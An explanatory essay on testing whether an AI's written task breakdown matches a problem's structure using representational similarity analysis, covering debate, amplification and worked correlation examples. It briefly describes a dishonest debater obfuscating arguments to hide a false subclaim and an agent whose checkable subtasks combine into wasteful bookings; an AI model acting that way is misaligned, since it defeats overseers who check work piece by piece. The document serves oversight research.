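# Testing whether an AI's task breakdown matches the structure of the problem

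## Why task breakdowns need checking, and what similarity analysis offers

A task breakdown, or task decomposition, divides a task into subtasks, which may be divided further. It may also state which subtasks depend on which others. Recipes and builders' schedules are examples. AI systems that run on large language models now write their own breakdowns. Given a large job, a model drafts a plan, assigns the subtasks to copies of itself or to other models, and combines the results. A person who wants to check the outcome often has the time or competence to check only the pieces. Checking the pieces is enough only if the breakdown itself is sound. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two systems by looking at which items each one treats as alike. It might offer a way to test the breakdown itself.

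*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, by Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group of friends using three subtasks: ask one person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that suits everybody, and book a table at a given restaurant. Each subtask is harmless and easy to check. The agent can ask everyone, find a restaurant they all like, and book once. Or it can go through the friends one by one, book a table at every restaurant each of them names, and look for one that suits everybody afterwards. With six friends who name three places each, that makes eighteen bookings. A checker who reads the subtasks one at a time will find nothing wrong with either version, because the subtasks are worded identically in both and the fault is in their order and nesting.

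### Overseeing work through its parts

People break tasks down mainly because they can't always judge the finished work directly. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. People may be poor at judging the designs as a whole, and data on how such systems turn out take about ten years to arrive. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this case to argue for breaking the decision into smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what risks each carries. Those questions split again, into how often the system would be out of service or what maintenance would cost, and a person then weighs the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same scheme as one option for training AI agents on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Humans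 check the easier subtasks, and their judgements pass up to the main task.

Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gets an answer to each from a copy of the AI in training, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This makes it a better assistant, so the person and the new copies can take on harder questions in the next round. In the experiments, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, and the tasks were five small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned them almost as fast as it did when trained on the true answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the hand-written algorithm per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of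 examples. But the researchers had written the breakdowns themselves and knew that they worked. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

Recursive debate sets two AIs against each other in front of a human judge. One AI breaks its claim into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to attack, and the first has to break that one down in turn, until the dispute has shrunk to something the judge can settle directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. The argument narrows to a single call to a library, and then to whether the version of the library in use matches its documentation. The judge looks up the version and never has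 to understand the rest of the code. (Their paper is mainly about a weakness of such debates, obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one.)

In a debate, how easily an opponent can catch an error depends a good deal on how the answers combine. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI that defends a claim because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If the AI counts 66 in favour and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so one random check catches an error about a quarter of the time. If the AI counts 50 in favour, a single wrong entry could overturn the claim, so the opponent has to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' proposed protocol, an AI that offers such a close split loses the debate.

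Their proofs assume that both debaters accept a simple rule for combining answers before they start, and that whenever the rule accepts a split, correct answers to the subclaims must give the correct answer to the whole. Li and colleagues require that a human can easily verify this second property. That seems reasonable for a majority vote over papers, but much less obviously so for a forty-step engineering plan that a model wrote on its own.

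Models increasingly write such plans on their own. In the proposal by Mai and colleagues, a model learns to split tasks. A planner with more than human ability divides a hard task into subtasks. A weaker, human-level AI, which its developers keep realigning as human values change, solves each subtask and grades the solution. The planner then assembles the solutions, and an automatic verifier checks whether the combined answer is correct. The planner's reward is the verifier's result plus the sum of the grades. The project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, adds that the planner must state its subtasks in a constrained format and keep each one within the weaker model's competence. The human-level AI therefore grades only the pieces, and the verifier checks the whole only for correctness. The agent that made eighteen bookings might well pass, because one of its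 tables is at a restaurant that everybody likes.

Mai and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They assume that if the solutions to the subtasks accord with human values, the complete solution will too, and they call this part-to-complete generalization. They expect it to hold to some extent because the planner may learn the intent behind the grades, much as strong models seem to do when weaker models supervise them. However, they report no experiments and call for someone to measure it. Two of their suggested remedies concern the structure of the breakdown. One is to restrict how the subtasks may be combined (a ban on nested loops would have blocked the bad booking program). The other is to keep the subtasks from becoming too simple, because simpler subtasks leave more of the logic to the step that combines them.

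There is a little evidence that pieces can be too small. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) reports tests of harnesses, the software that structures a model's work from outside. In one test, an agent had to reach a sum of 100 through a series of intermediate goals. Its pass rate peaked when the gap between goals matched the amount of progress the agent could control. With too many goals, the errors at each one accumulated and moved the final total away from 100. This addition game is very different from a research project or a transit plan, but changing only how the task was split determined whether the agent reached the target.

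### Fit, faithfulness and truth

"Is this breakdown any good?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the breakdown fits the task. A breakdown for comparing two transit designs fits badly if it leaves out maintenance, or if it treats construction cost and construction disruption as unrelated when the same tunnel causes both. This holds even if every answer under it is true. Fit depends on how well the breakdown matches the structure of the problem, so we can ask about it before anyone has solved a subtask.

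Another question is whether the model follows the breakdown. A breakdown is faithful if the model's later computation and actions depend on it. A model could write a sensible outline of the transit comparison and then reach its answer some other way. Iterated amplification allows this by design. It uses the breakdown only to generate training data, and Christiano and colleagues note that the trained agent may end up solving the task "in a totally different way". They count this as an advantage because working through separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating a problem as a whole, but it is a drawback for an overseer who reads the breakdown to learn what the model is doing.

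The answers themselves also need checking, because a breakdown can fit the task and the model can follow it exactly while one cost estimate is wrong. This is the most familiar kind of check, but it isn't always possible. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies harnesses in which a controlling model splits a long task and delegates parts of it in separate calls. For the harness that delegated most, the researchers scored the delegated answers against known correct ones. One benchmark, with 25 types of task, had no known correct answers for individual calls, so they could not score those calls.

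RSA is mainly useful for testing fit. It can't test truth, because replacing a breakdown's true answers with false ones doesn't change how it groups the work. It may help test faithfulness, but only if the researcher also has data on the model's internals or behavior.

### Comparing systems that share no units

RSA was developed to solve a practical problem in brain research. A scanner records activity in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a computer model of vision has artificial units, and researchers don't know which unit corresponds to which voxel. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, scanner and electrode recordings, or different species. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a comparison that doesn't require matching units. Researchers present the same items to both systems and, within each system,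 measure how different the responses to every pair of items are. This produces a table of distances for each system, called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The two tables can be compared directly because their rows and columns represent the same items.

The distance can be simple. A page by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a common choice, one minus the correlation between the two response patterns. It is 0 when the patterns rise and fall together perfectly, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. Maps give a rough analogy. Suppose the same numbered pins mark the towns on two maps. Someone who can't read the script on either map, and doesn't know which way up they go, can still tell whether they show the same country, because pins that are close together on one should be close together on the other.

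Similarity analysis can compare very different systems. In an early application, Kriegeskorte, Kiani, Bandettini and colleagues compared a region of the visual system in monkeys and humans, using electrodes in the monkeys and brain scans in the humans. No electrode in a monkey corresponds to a particular voxel in a human scan, but both sets of recordings give a distance between any two stimuli. The researchers also treated each stimulus as a separate condition and used no predefined groups in the design or analysis, so any groups that appeared in the distance matrices came from the brains. Anyone testing a grouping needs the same precaution, because otherwise the test will find the groups the experimenter put in.

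*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) describes the method in three steps. First, the researcher estimates the distance between every pair of items in the brain data and assembles the distances into a matrix. Second, the researcher builds a matrix for each candidate model and scores how well it predicts the brain's matrix, often using a correlation. Third, the researcher uses statistical inference to test whether a model predicts better than chance or better than its rivals, and whether the result would hold for new subjects and new items. The third step is the attractive one for judging task breakdowns, because it is easy to see that two outlines look similar but harder to tell whether they are more similar than two unrelated outlines would be, and by how much.

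### Carrying the method over to written breakdowns

To apply RSA to a breakdown, we would use steps as the items. These are a fixed list of small units of the task that every breakdown being compared has to place somewhere. In the transit case, four of them might be comparing average speeds, estimating common delays, estimating construction costs and estimating maintenance costs. A breakdown that groups the first two under usefulness and the last two under cost puts the steps in each pair close together and the two pairs far apart. Another breakdown may use different headings and go three levels deeper, but it still implies a distance between every pair of steps. A reference structure also implies these distances. It is the grouping or set of dependencies we test the breakdown against, such as an experienced engineer's account of which steps belong together.

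No published study appears to have done this with the text of a model's breakdown, though some recent work comes close. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how humans and language models relate personality traits to one another. The human and model matrices of these relations correlated at 0.765. When the researchers shuffled the order of the traits in the models' matrix, the correlations clustered around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037. A test of breakdowns would need the same kind of inference, with steps in place of traits.

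The experiments in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) are closer in another respect, because the researchers knew the right structure. They used toy languages whose hidden categories of meaning they had defined themselves. They built an ideal matrix from those categories and a second one from surface labels alone, and tracked how well each matched the similarities inside a language model. However, the items were pieces of text in an artificial language, not tasks, and the similarities came from the model's internal states. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a LessWrong post, discusses measures of distance between tasks and suggests comparing the clusters of subtasks inside GPT-3 with those inside GPT-4 to see which merge or split. Those clusters are also internal to the model, unlike a plan that the model writes out for a human reader.

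Testing written breakdowns with RSA is therefore a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have tried on other material, and some may not carry over easily. A brain scan gives many noisy numbers for each item, from which researchers can calculate the distances between items. But an outline is a single short text, so somebody has to decide how far apart its steps are before there is anything to compare.

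## Turning a breakdown into distances and scoring the match

RSA needs the same items in both systems, but two freely written breakdowns don't share a set of items unless someone supplies one. One model might plan a customer survey under the headings "design", "fieldwork" and "reporting", while another lists twelve tasks, starting with "agree the budget". A matrix built from the first plan has no row for the budget, so we can't compare the two plans entry by entry.

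### A fixed list of steps

The fixed list of steps solves this, provided the researcher writes it before reading any breakdown. For a small survey, eight steps are enough: (a) write the questions, (b) pilot them on a few people, (c) draw the sample, (d) send the invitations, (e) clean the answers, (f) analyse them, (g) draw the charts and (h) write the text. The steps should be small enough that no breakdown splits one. A step called "deal with the answers" would belong to two parts of any plan that separates cleaning from analysis.

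A researcher can give the model this list and ask it to arrange the steps, or let the model plan freely and then sort its steps under the list's headings. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried both approaches with nine language models. They used 2,417 questions that require several facts in succession, each with a known correct set of sub-questions and dependencies. When Llama-3.1-70B received the correct sub-questions and answers and only had to link them, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on the links. When it also had to write the sub-questions, it recovered 61% of the correct links. The two figures use slightly different measures, but the most common error also changed, to a breakdown with too few steps, which a ready-made list conceals. Providing the list gives cleaner data, but sorting the steps of a freely written plan comes closer to what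 an overseer needs to know.

Software can match the subtasks. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) turn the text of each subtask into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two subtasks count as a possible match if the similarity of their embeddings passes a threshold. Since one subtask may resemble several others, an algorithm then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

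The result depends heavily on the threshold and the embedding model. When Liu and colleagues re-matched the same breakdowns under different settings, the average share of correct steps that were matched ranged from 0.18 to 0.91. Even at a single threshold, three embedding models gave 0.84, 0.62 and 0.52. The ranking of the nine language models stayed much the same throughout, so automatic matching may be good enough for deciding which model plans better, but it is a poor basis for judging a particular plan.

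Rewording steps can lower a structural score even when the structure hasn't changed. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of 4,973 workflows. In some copies they rephrased steps but kept every step and link in place, so a score for structure should have stayed at 1. When a tenth of the steps were reworded, 20% of the copies scored below 1. When half were reworded, 59% did, and the lowest score was 0.27. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes another approach, in which a language model reads both plans and sorts each human-written step into a category such as "perfect match" or "missing".

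 The sorting model can probably see past a paraphrase, but its own errors then become part of the measurement.

A person can sort eight steps, or even forty, into the plan's subtasks by hand, preferably without having seen the reference structure. If a plan has one subtask called "prepare the questionnaire", steps a and b both go there. Steps that the plan leaves out are harder to handle, and the way we handle them affects the score, as the survey example will show.

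### Distance in a tree

Biologists dealt with a similar problem in 1962, when Sokal and Rohlf wanted to compare trees that classified the same organisms. *Cophenetic metrics for phylogenetic trees, after Sokal and Rohlf* (Cardona, Mir and colleagues, 2013) describes their method. For each pair of organisms, they found the lowest branching point above both and recorded its level in the tree. This gave them a table of numbers for each tree, and they calculated the correlation between the two tables. The method is very nearly the same as RSA, which was introduced 46 years later.

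The cophenetic distance between two steps is the height of the smallest branch that contains both. Suppose the reference for the survey divides the project into gathering answers (a to d) and reporting on them (e to h). Each half contains two pairs, so the tree is ((ab)(cd))((ef)(gh)). The distance between two steps is 1 if they are in the same pair, 2 if they are in the same half but different pairs, and 3 if they are in different halves.

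| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **d** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **e** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **f** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **g** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **h** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

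The table is symmetric and its diagonal is always zero, so the information is in the 28 entries above the diagonal.

Real breakdowns are rarely this even. A plan might have one main heading that covers only a and b, and another that covers e and a subheading for c and d. Counting levels from the bottom, a and b are as close as c and d, since each pair shares a branch with nothing else in it. Counting from the top, a and b are only as close as c and e, because both pairs split directly under a main heading. Either convention is acceptable, but the researcher has to choose one beforehand and use it for every breakdown.

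Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used RSA to compare the activations of language networks with the syntax trees of sentences. Each sentence had its own tree, and the similarity of two sentences depended on how many tree fragments they shared. A breakdown is a single tree with the items as its leaves, so it needs the cophenetic distance instead. Both methods then correlate the entries above the diagonals of the two matrices.

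### Distance in a dependency graph

Some breakdowns show which earlier results each step needs. In the survey, the pilot needs the questions, the invitations need both the piloted questions and the sample, cleaning needs the returned answers, and analysis needs the cleaned ones. The charts and the text both need the analysis. We can draw these dependencies as a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that use its result. The usual distance between two steps is path length, the number of arrows on the shortest route between them, ignoring the arrows' direction.

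Path length and cophenetic distance can differ greatly even when a plan is sensible. Sending invitations (d) and cleaning answers (e) are as far apart as possible in the tree, because they belong to different halves of the project, but they are neighbours in the graph. Over all 28 pairs, the correlation between the survey's tree distances and path lengths is only 0.66. A breakdown that groups work by type could therefore score badly against a dependency graph even if it contains no mistakes, so the reference has to be the same kind of structure as the breakdown.

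Ignoring the arrows also throws away information. If we reverse every arrow, the plan starts with the text and ends with writing the questions, yet all the path lengths stay the same and the match is perfect. Models do reverse links, as Liu and colleagues found with questions about family relationships. Researchers who care about direction should therefore check the arrows separately, for example by counting how many of the reference's directed links the breakdown contains.

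One dependency graph often permits several orders for a plan's steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a written solution as one of the orders that the task's graph allows. The survey allows six, because the sample can come before, between or after the questions and the pilot, and the charts can come before or after the text. Usefully, neither distance depends on which of the six a model writes down, but neither penalises an impossible order.

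Path length has its own weakness, because redundant links shorten it. A model might add an arrow from a to h because the text of the report ultimately depends on the questions. That arrow is loosely correct, but it cuts the path between a and h from five links to one and brings three other pairs closer together. Liu and colleagues told their models to list only immediate prerequisites, but Llama-3.1-70B still replaced a correct link with a shortcut in 19% of cases when it was given the steps and only had to link them.

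Neither distance accounts for conditions, such as an instruction to rewrite the questions if the pilot goes badly, or for the content of each subtask. If a plan "draws the sample" by emailing everyone in the address book, step c is still in the right place. A plan can easily have good structure and bad content. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 fixed sub-questions, it scored 0.98 on the links between them and 0.47 on the answers, although the answer score counts shared words and may be too low for correct answers that are worded differently.

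The restaurant agent, whose two versions had identically worded subtasks, is a partial exception. In the bad version, the loop over the friends contains both asking and booking, while in the good version it contains only asking. If you draw loops as branches, the tree distances will reflect this difference. But three subtasks give only three distances, which is far too few for any statistics.

### What two swaps cost

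Suppose a model's breakdown of the survey is right except that b and c are swapped, so its tree is ((ac)(bd))((ef)(gh)). It groups writing the questions with drawing the sample, and piloting with sending the invitations. Another breakdown swaps d and e instead, giving ((ab)(ce))((df)(gh)). Each breakdown swaps one pair of adjacent steps in the list.

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. The reference distances add up to 68, so their mean is 68/28, and their squared deviations from the mean add up to 104/7. Both faulty trees have the same shape as the reference, so their distances have the same mean and spread. In that case the formula for r simplifies to

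r = 1 − 7D/208,

where D is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding distances.

Swapping b and c changes four distances by one each. The distances between a and b and between c and d rise from 1 to 2, while those between a and c and between b and d fall from 2 to 1. So D is 4 and r is 90/104, or 0.87. Swapping d and e changes twelve distances, eight by one and four by two. So D is 8 + 16 = 24 and r is 20/104, or 0.19.

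The penalty for the second swap is six times as large because that swap crosses the top division. Steps b and c belong to the same half, so exchanging them leaves their distances to everything in the other half at 3. Swapping d and e puts d at distance 3 from its former neighbours a, b and c, and closer to f, g and h. Likewise, e ends up at distance 3 from f, g and h, and closer to a, b and c. Three times as many pairs change as in the first swap, and the average squared change is twice as large. Cardona and colleagues prove more generally, for their own measure, that rearranging the inside of a branch affects only pairs within that branch.

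For the survey, this weighting seems about right. If d and e are swapped, someone who checks only the answer-gathering half of the plan would miss the step of sending invitations. But the weighting depends on the shape of the tree, not on how much harm an error would cause. Separating the pilot from the questions might ruin the survey, yet it carries only a small penalty.

When a plan omits a step, the score can depend heavily on the rules for filing. Suppose a plan has no pilot (step b) but is otherwise identical to the reference. If we drop b from both matrices, the remaining 21 distances agree perfectly and r is 1. If we treat b as a separate branch at distance 3 from every other step, r is 0.81. Dropping the step keeps the omission from lowering the correlation, so a study that does this should at least report the number of missing steps next to the correlation.

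### Choosing a correlation

Pearson's r treats the heights 1, 2 and 3 as evenly spaced measurements, but in a breakdown they are only levels. We have no basis for saying that the two halves of the survey are three times as far apart as the steps in a pair. If we set the top level to 10 instead of 3, the b–c swap scores 0.996, almost the same as a perfect match, and the d–e swap falls to 0.13. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, raise a similar concern about brain data and recommend correlations that use only the rank order of the distances.

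Spearman's correlation replaces each distance with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. Equal distances share the average of their ranks. Breakdowns produce many ties. In the survey, the 28 distances take only three values, so four share rank 2.5, eight share 8.5 and sixteen share 20.5.

Kendall's tau-a compares distances two at a time. For 28 distances there are 378 comparisons. Each one counts +1 if both matrices put the two distances in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and 0 if the distances are tied in either matrix. The total divided by 378 is tau-a. Because the reference has ties in 154 comparisons, even an exact copy of it scores 224/378, or 0.59, rather than 1.

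The table gives the scores for the reference, the two swaps and a vaguer plan that only splits the survey into the correct halves. The last column is rho-a, a variant of Spearman's correlation that I define below using random tie-breaking.

| Breakdown | Pearson | Spearman | Tau-a | Rho-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| b and c swapped | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
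| d and e swapped | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Two halves, no pairs | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Pearson and Spearman rank the vague plan above the b–c swap, while tau-a and rho-a narrowly reverse the order. One could argue for either order, since the vague plan contains no false grouping. Noisy reference data cause a more serious problem. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from twelve people looking at 92 images, so they knew the true structure. Two simplified models that sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher than the true model under Spearman's correlation, but the true model came first under tau-a.

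This can happen with the survey. Suppose experts rate all 28 distances without ties, and they place every pair within a half closer together than every pair across the halves, but are less consistent about the finer divisions. The full tree and the vague plan make the same predictions about the halves. The full tree also predicts that each of its four closest pairs is closer than each of the eight pairs at the next level, which adds 32 predictions. Under tau-a, the full tree beats the vague plan if at least 17 of these 32 agree with the experts. Under Spearman, it needs at least 24. Spearman's formula divides by the spread of a model's own ranks, and ties reduce that spread, so a plan gains by leaving distinctions out. This is a problem when testing breakdowns, because a couple of broad headings are the easiest breakdown to write.

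Tau-a is slow for large matrices. Forty steps give 780 distances and more than 300,000 comparisons, and a permutation test repeats the calculation thousands of times. Schütt and colleagues recommend rho-a as a faster alternative. It is the average Spearman correlation we would get by breaking all ties at random, and it has a direct formula:

ρₐ = 12 Σxᵢyᵢ / (n³ − n) − 3(n + 1) / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of distances, and x and y are their ranks in the two matrices, with ties averaged. In the example with the experts, rho-a also gives the full tree a higher score when at least 17 predictions are correct. Either tau-a or rho-a would be a sensible default for most breakdowns.

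### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare neural networks often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from similarities instead of distances. For a tree, we can define the similarity of two steps as the number of groups they share below the top level, counting each step as a group of its own. A step then has similarity 3 with itself, 2 with its partner, 1 with the other steps in its half and 0 with the rest. Each similarity equals 3 minus the distance.

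The next operation is centering, which adjusts the matrix so that every row and column averages zero. CKA multiplies the corresponding entries of the two centered matrices, adds up the products and divides by the value that would make a perfect match equal 1. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, write it as

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

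where K and L are the similarity matrices and HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is the scaled sum of products. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between the two matrices. It is a close relative of RSA, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) also notes.

Cloos and colleagues found twelve versions of CKA in five code packages, and the versions can give very different scores for the same data. In the survey, the standard estimate of HSIC gives 0.94 for the b–c swap and 0.66 for the d–e swap. These scores are higher than Pearson's 0.87 and 0.19, mainly because the calculation includes the diagonal, where every step is perfectly similar to itself in any breakdown. Another common estimate sets the diagonal to zero and corrects for bias. It matches Pearson's r exactly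 here, but would match it less closely in a less regular tree. A breakdown that has barely any relation to the reference could therefore have a CKA score of 0.66.

### Why 28 distances are not 28 observations

A standard significance test for a correlation assumes that each pair of numbers is an independent observation. The survey's 28 distances aren't independent, because they all come from the placement of eight steps. Each step is used in seven distances, so moving one step can change seven at once, and swapping d and e changed twelve.

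The tree also requires that, for any three steps, the two largest cophenetic distances be equal. If a and b are at distance 1 and b and c are at distance 2, then a and c must also be at distance 2. That third distance adds no information, but the textbook formula would count it as new evidence.

Schütt and colleagues point out the same problem in brain data, where adding one stimulus adds a row of distances to the matrix. The problem remains with longer lists, since forty steps give 780 distances but only forty placements. A formula that uses 780 as its sample size will make weak matches look far more certain than they are. A p-value for the survey's 0.87 therefore has to come from shuffling the eight steps, keeping each step's distances attached to it.

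## Where the reference structure comes from

The survey's reference tree groups the pilot with the questions and the charts with the text. Someone else might have grouped the work by skill, putting the two writing jobs (a and h) together and the data handling (e and f) together, which would have changed every breakdown's score. A low score counts against a breakdown only if we have some reason to trust the reference, and references from different sources measure quite different things.

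### Dependencies fixed by construction

Researchers can be most certain of a structure they built into the task themselves. A study by He and colleagues, for example, gave language models exercises with data structures, the standard ways programs arrange stored information. One exercise is to build a binary search tree, which keeps smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right. To build it from 1, 2 and 3, the solver inserts each number in turn. Since each insertion starts from the tree the previous one left, the dependency graph is a chain. Other exercises have graphs with branches that later merge.

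*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* proposes toy tasks with a tree structure. Each subtask is a stack of small logical functions, and a binary string records which function it uses at each layer. Subtasks 01101 and 01111, for example, share their first three layers and differ at the fourth. The number of shared layers gives the pairwise distances needed for a cophenetic matrix.

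These references take very little effort to produce, because a program can generate thousands of tasks along with their graphs. They are useful for testing whether RSA can recover a known structure at all. However, real problems such as designing a transit system aren't composed of logical functions. The graph also describes the designer's procedure, and other procedures may reach the same answer.

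Suppose a solver must insert 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5 and 7 into a tree, in that order. The designer's graph is a chain of seven insertions. But the solver might put 4 at the top, then build the left side from 2, 1 and 3 and the right side from 6, 5 and 7 separately. Each insertion then depends only on the insertion of the number directly above it, and the finished tree is the same. Over all 21 pairs of insertions, the path lengths in the two graphs have a correlation of −0.09, so a correct breakdown would look unrelated to the "true" structure.

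When a task wasn't built with a known structure, experiments can sometimes reveal its dependencies. *LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the software tools that AI agents use. The system runs one tool, passes its output to a second tool and checks that the second one works. It then returns to the same saved state and runs the second tool again with a made-up value, or with no value if the input is optional. If the second tool works with the real output but fails without it, the system records a dependency. Some tools affect each other without passing any value, as when a user has to log in first, so the system also tries the second tool before and after running the first.

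This is about as close to a plain fact about a task as a reference can get, but it holds only for the inputs and starting states that the researchers tried. It also requires a task that can fail repeatedly without much harm, such as logging in to a computer. Researchers couldn't dig a tunnel again without a soil survey just to test whether the survey was needed.

### Human groupings

People can supply a reference by judging either which steps need which others or which steps belong together. In *CaT-BENCH* (2024), which uses recipes, one step must come before another if it satisfies a condition the later step requires, or if the later step changes or combines its results. There is no comparable definition of which steps belong together, so that judgment depends more on taste.

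Even the narrower question takes some effort to answer well. For *MATEO*, Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi (2026) paid 54 crowdworkers to draw dependency graphs for 315 Italian recipes of about 16 steps each. Five recipes took around 50 minutes at £9.60 an hour, so each graph cost about £1.60 in wages. Finding people who could do the work was harder. Applicants had to reach 65% accuracy on two test recipes, a threshold set at the 75th percentile of an earlier trial group, and the researchers still threw out 15 recipes because the graphs were poor. They couldn't afford to have several people draw each recipe, so most graphs rest on one person's judgement and don't show how much people would disagree, which a noise ceiling would have to take into account.

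An engineer's time costs far more than £9.60 an hour, and judging the similarity of every pair of steps in a forty-step task takes over an hour at five seconds a pair. Sorting cards into piles is quicker but gives only coarse distances.

Labels that people supply may also not reflect the underlying structure. Network scientists have long tested this by looking for groups of closely linked members and comparing them with known categories. *Community detection in networks* (2014) reports a poor match between groups and categories for every method tested.

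Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, explain why such a mismatch is hard to interpret. Their best-known example is a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often treat the factions as the correct grouping of the club's friendships. But under one standard statistical model, the most likely two-way split of the network separates leaders from followers. When the model allows for some members having more contacts than others, its best split is closer to the factions. The faction labels are also a little odd. One member backed the president but joined the instructor's side because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

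Peel and colleagues list four reasons why groups found in a network may not match the labels, and all four also apply to task breakdowns. The expert's grouping may have nothing to do with how the task works. The expert and the model may have captured different but real aspects of the task. The task may have no clear groups. Or the breakdown may be bad. The correlation is low in all four cases, but the model has made a mistake only in the last.

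### Similarity of meaning

Similarity of meaning is by far the easiest reference to get for a real task, because an embedding model can compare the descriptions of forty steps in seconds. But it measures what the steps are about, which may have little to do with how they connect. Suppose a cook is making a soup and a salad. "Chop the onions for the soup" and "chop the onions for the salad" are nearly the same sentence, but neither step uses the other's result. "Light the stove" resembles neither of them, yet the soup can't simmer without it. Embeddings would probably group the two onion steps together, even though a dependency graph would connect them only through the finished meal.

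The tool experiments by Li and colleagues include real cases of steps that depend on each other but don't sound alike. For a request to change a phone alarm, a search by embeddings ranked the tool for updating alarms first and the login tool, without which the update fails, 28th. In a set of chemistry tools, a necessary converter between two notations for molecules ranked 169th. On a benchmark of everyday app tasks, adding the tested dependencies raised the share of required tools that the search found from 28.7% to 40.7%.

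Comparing inputs and outputs instead of whole descriptions helps only partly. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a system that links two tools when an output of one resembles an input of the other. A tool that deletes all of a user's notes takes no input and returns no output, so this method leaves it unconnected. The system therefore uses a language model to add missing links and remove false ones.

Language models can make such judgements on a large scale. *ParaAgent* (2026) used four models to judge dependencies in a library of 50,011 tools. About 3.4 million judgements produced 147,503 links, of which 43,087 were strict requirements and the rest were looser preferences about order. A library of that size has 1.25 billion pairs, so the models judged only a shortlist, drawn up partly with embeddings. That shortlist may have left out dependencies like the one between the alarm and the login.

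### The split that makes planning cheapest

A more ambitious approach is to calculate which breakdown would be most useful. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that planning takes effort. Someone walking from work to an unfamiliar post office might first plan a route to a café they know, and then a route from there to the post office. The walk may be a little longer, but it takes less thought to plan.

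They treat a task as a map of places, with a start s and a goal g. A breakdown is a set Z of subgoals, which are places the planner may aim for on the way. A search method finds a route π to a subgoal z and takes time t to do so. The value of aiming for z is minus the length of the route, |π|, minus the search time, averaged over the routes and times that the method might produce:

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) · (−|π| − t).

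The planner chooses the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value:

V(s, g, Z) = max [R(s, z) + V(z, g, Z)].

The maximum runs over every z in Z and the goal itself, and V is zero at the goal. Since the same subgoals have to serve for many different trips, the value of the breakdown is an average over starts and goals, weighted by how often each trip occurs:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) · V(s, g, Z).

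The best breakdown is the Z with the highest V(Z).

To see whether people choose subgoals this way, Correa and colleagues generated all 11,117 connected maps with eight places. They drew 30 at random from the 1,676 that had enough long trips for an experiment. They recruited participants online in the United States. Of the 952 people who finished, they kept the 806 whose routes were reasonably efficient.

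Each participant learned one map by making 60 trips, half of them long and half a single move. The places were icons arranged at random in a circle, so participants could not infer the map's structure from distances on the screen. During a trip, they could see only the links from their current place. The researchers chose the short trips to even out how often participants visited each place. Otherwise, participants might have named the places they had seen most, which tended to be the ones the theory predicted.

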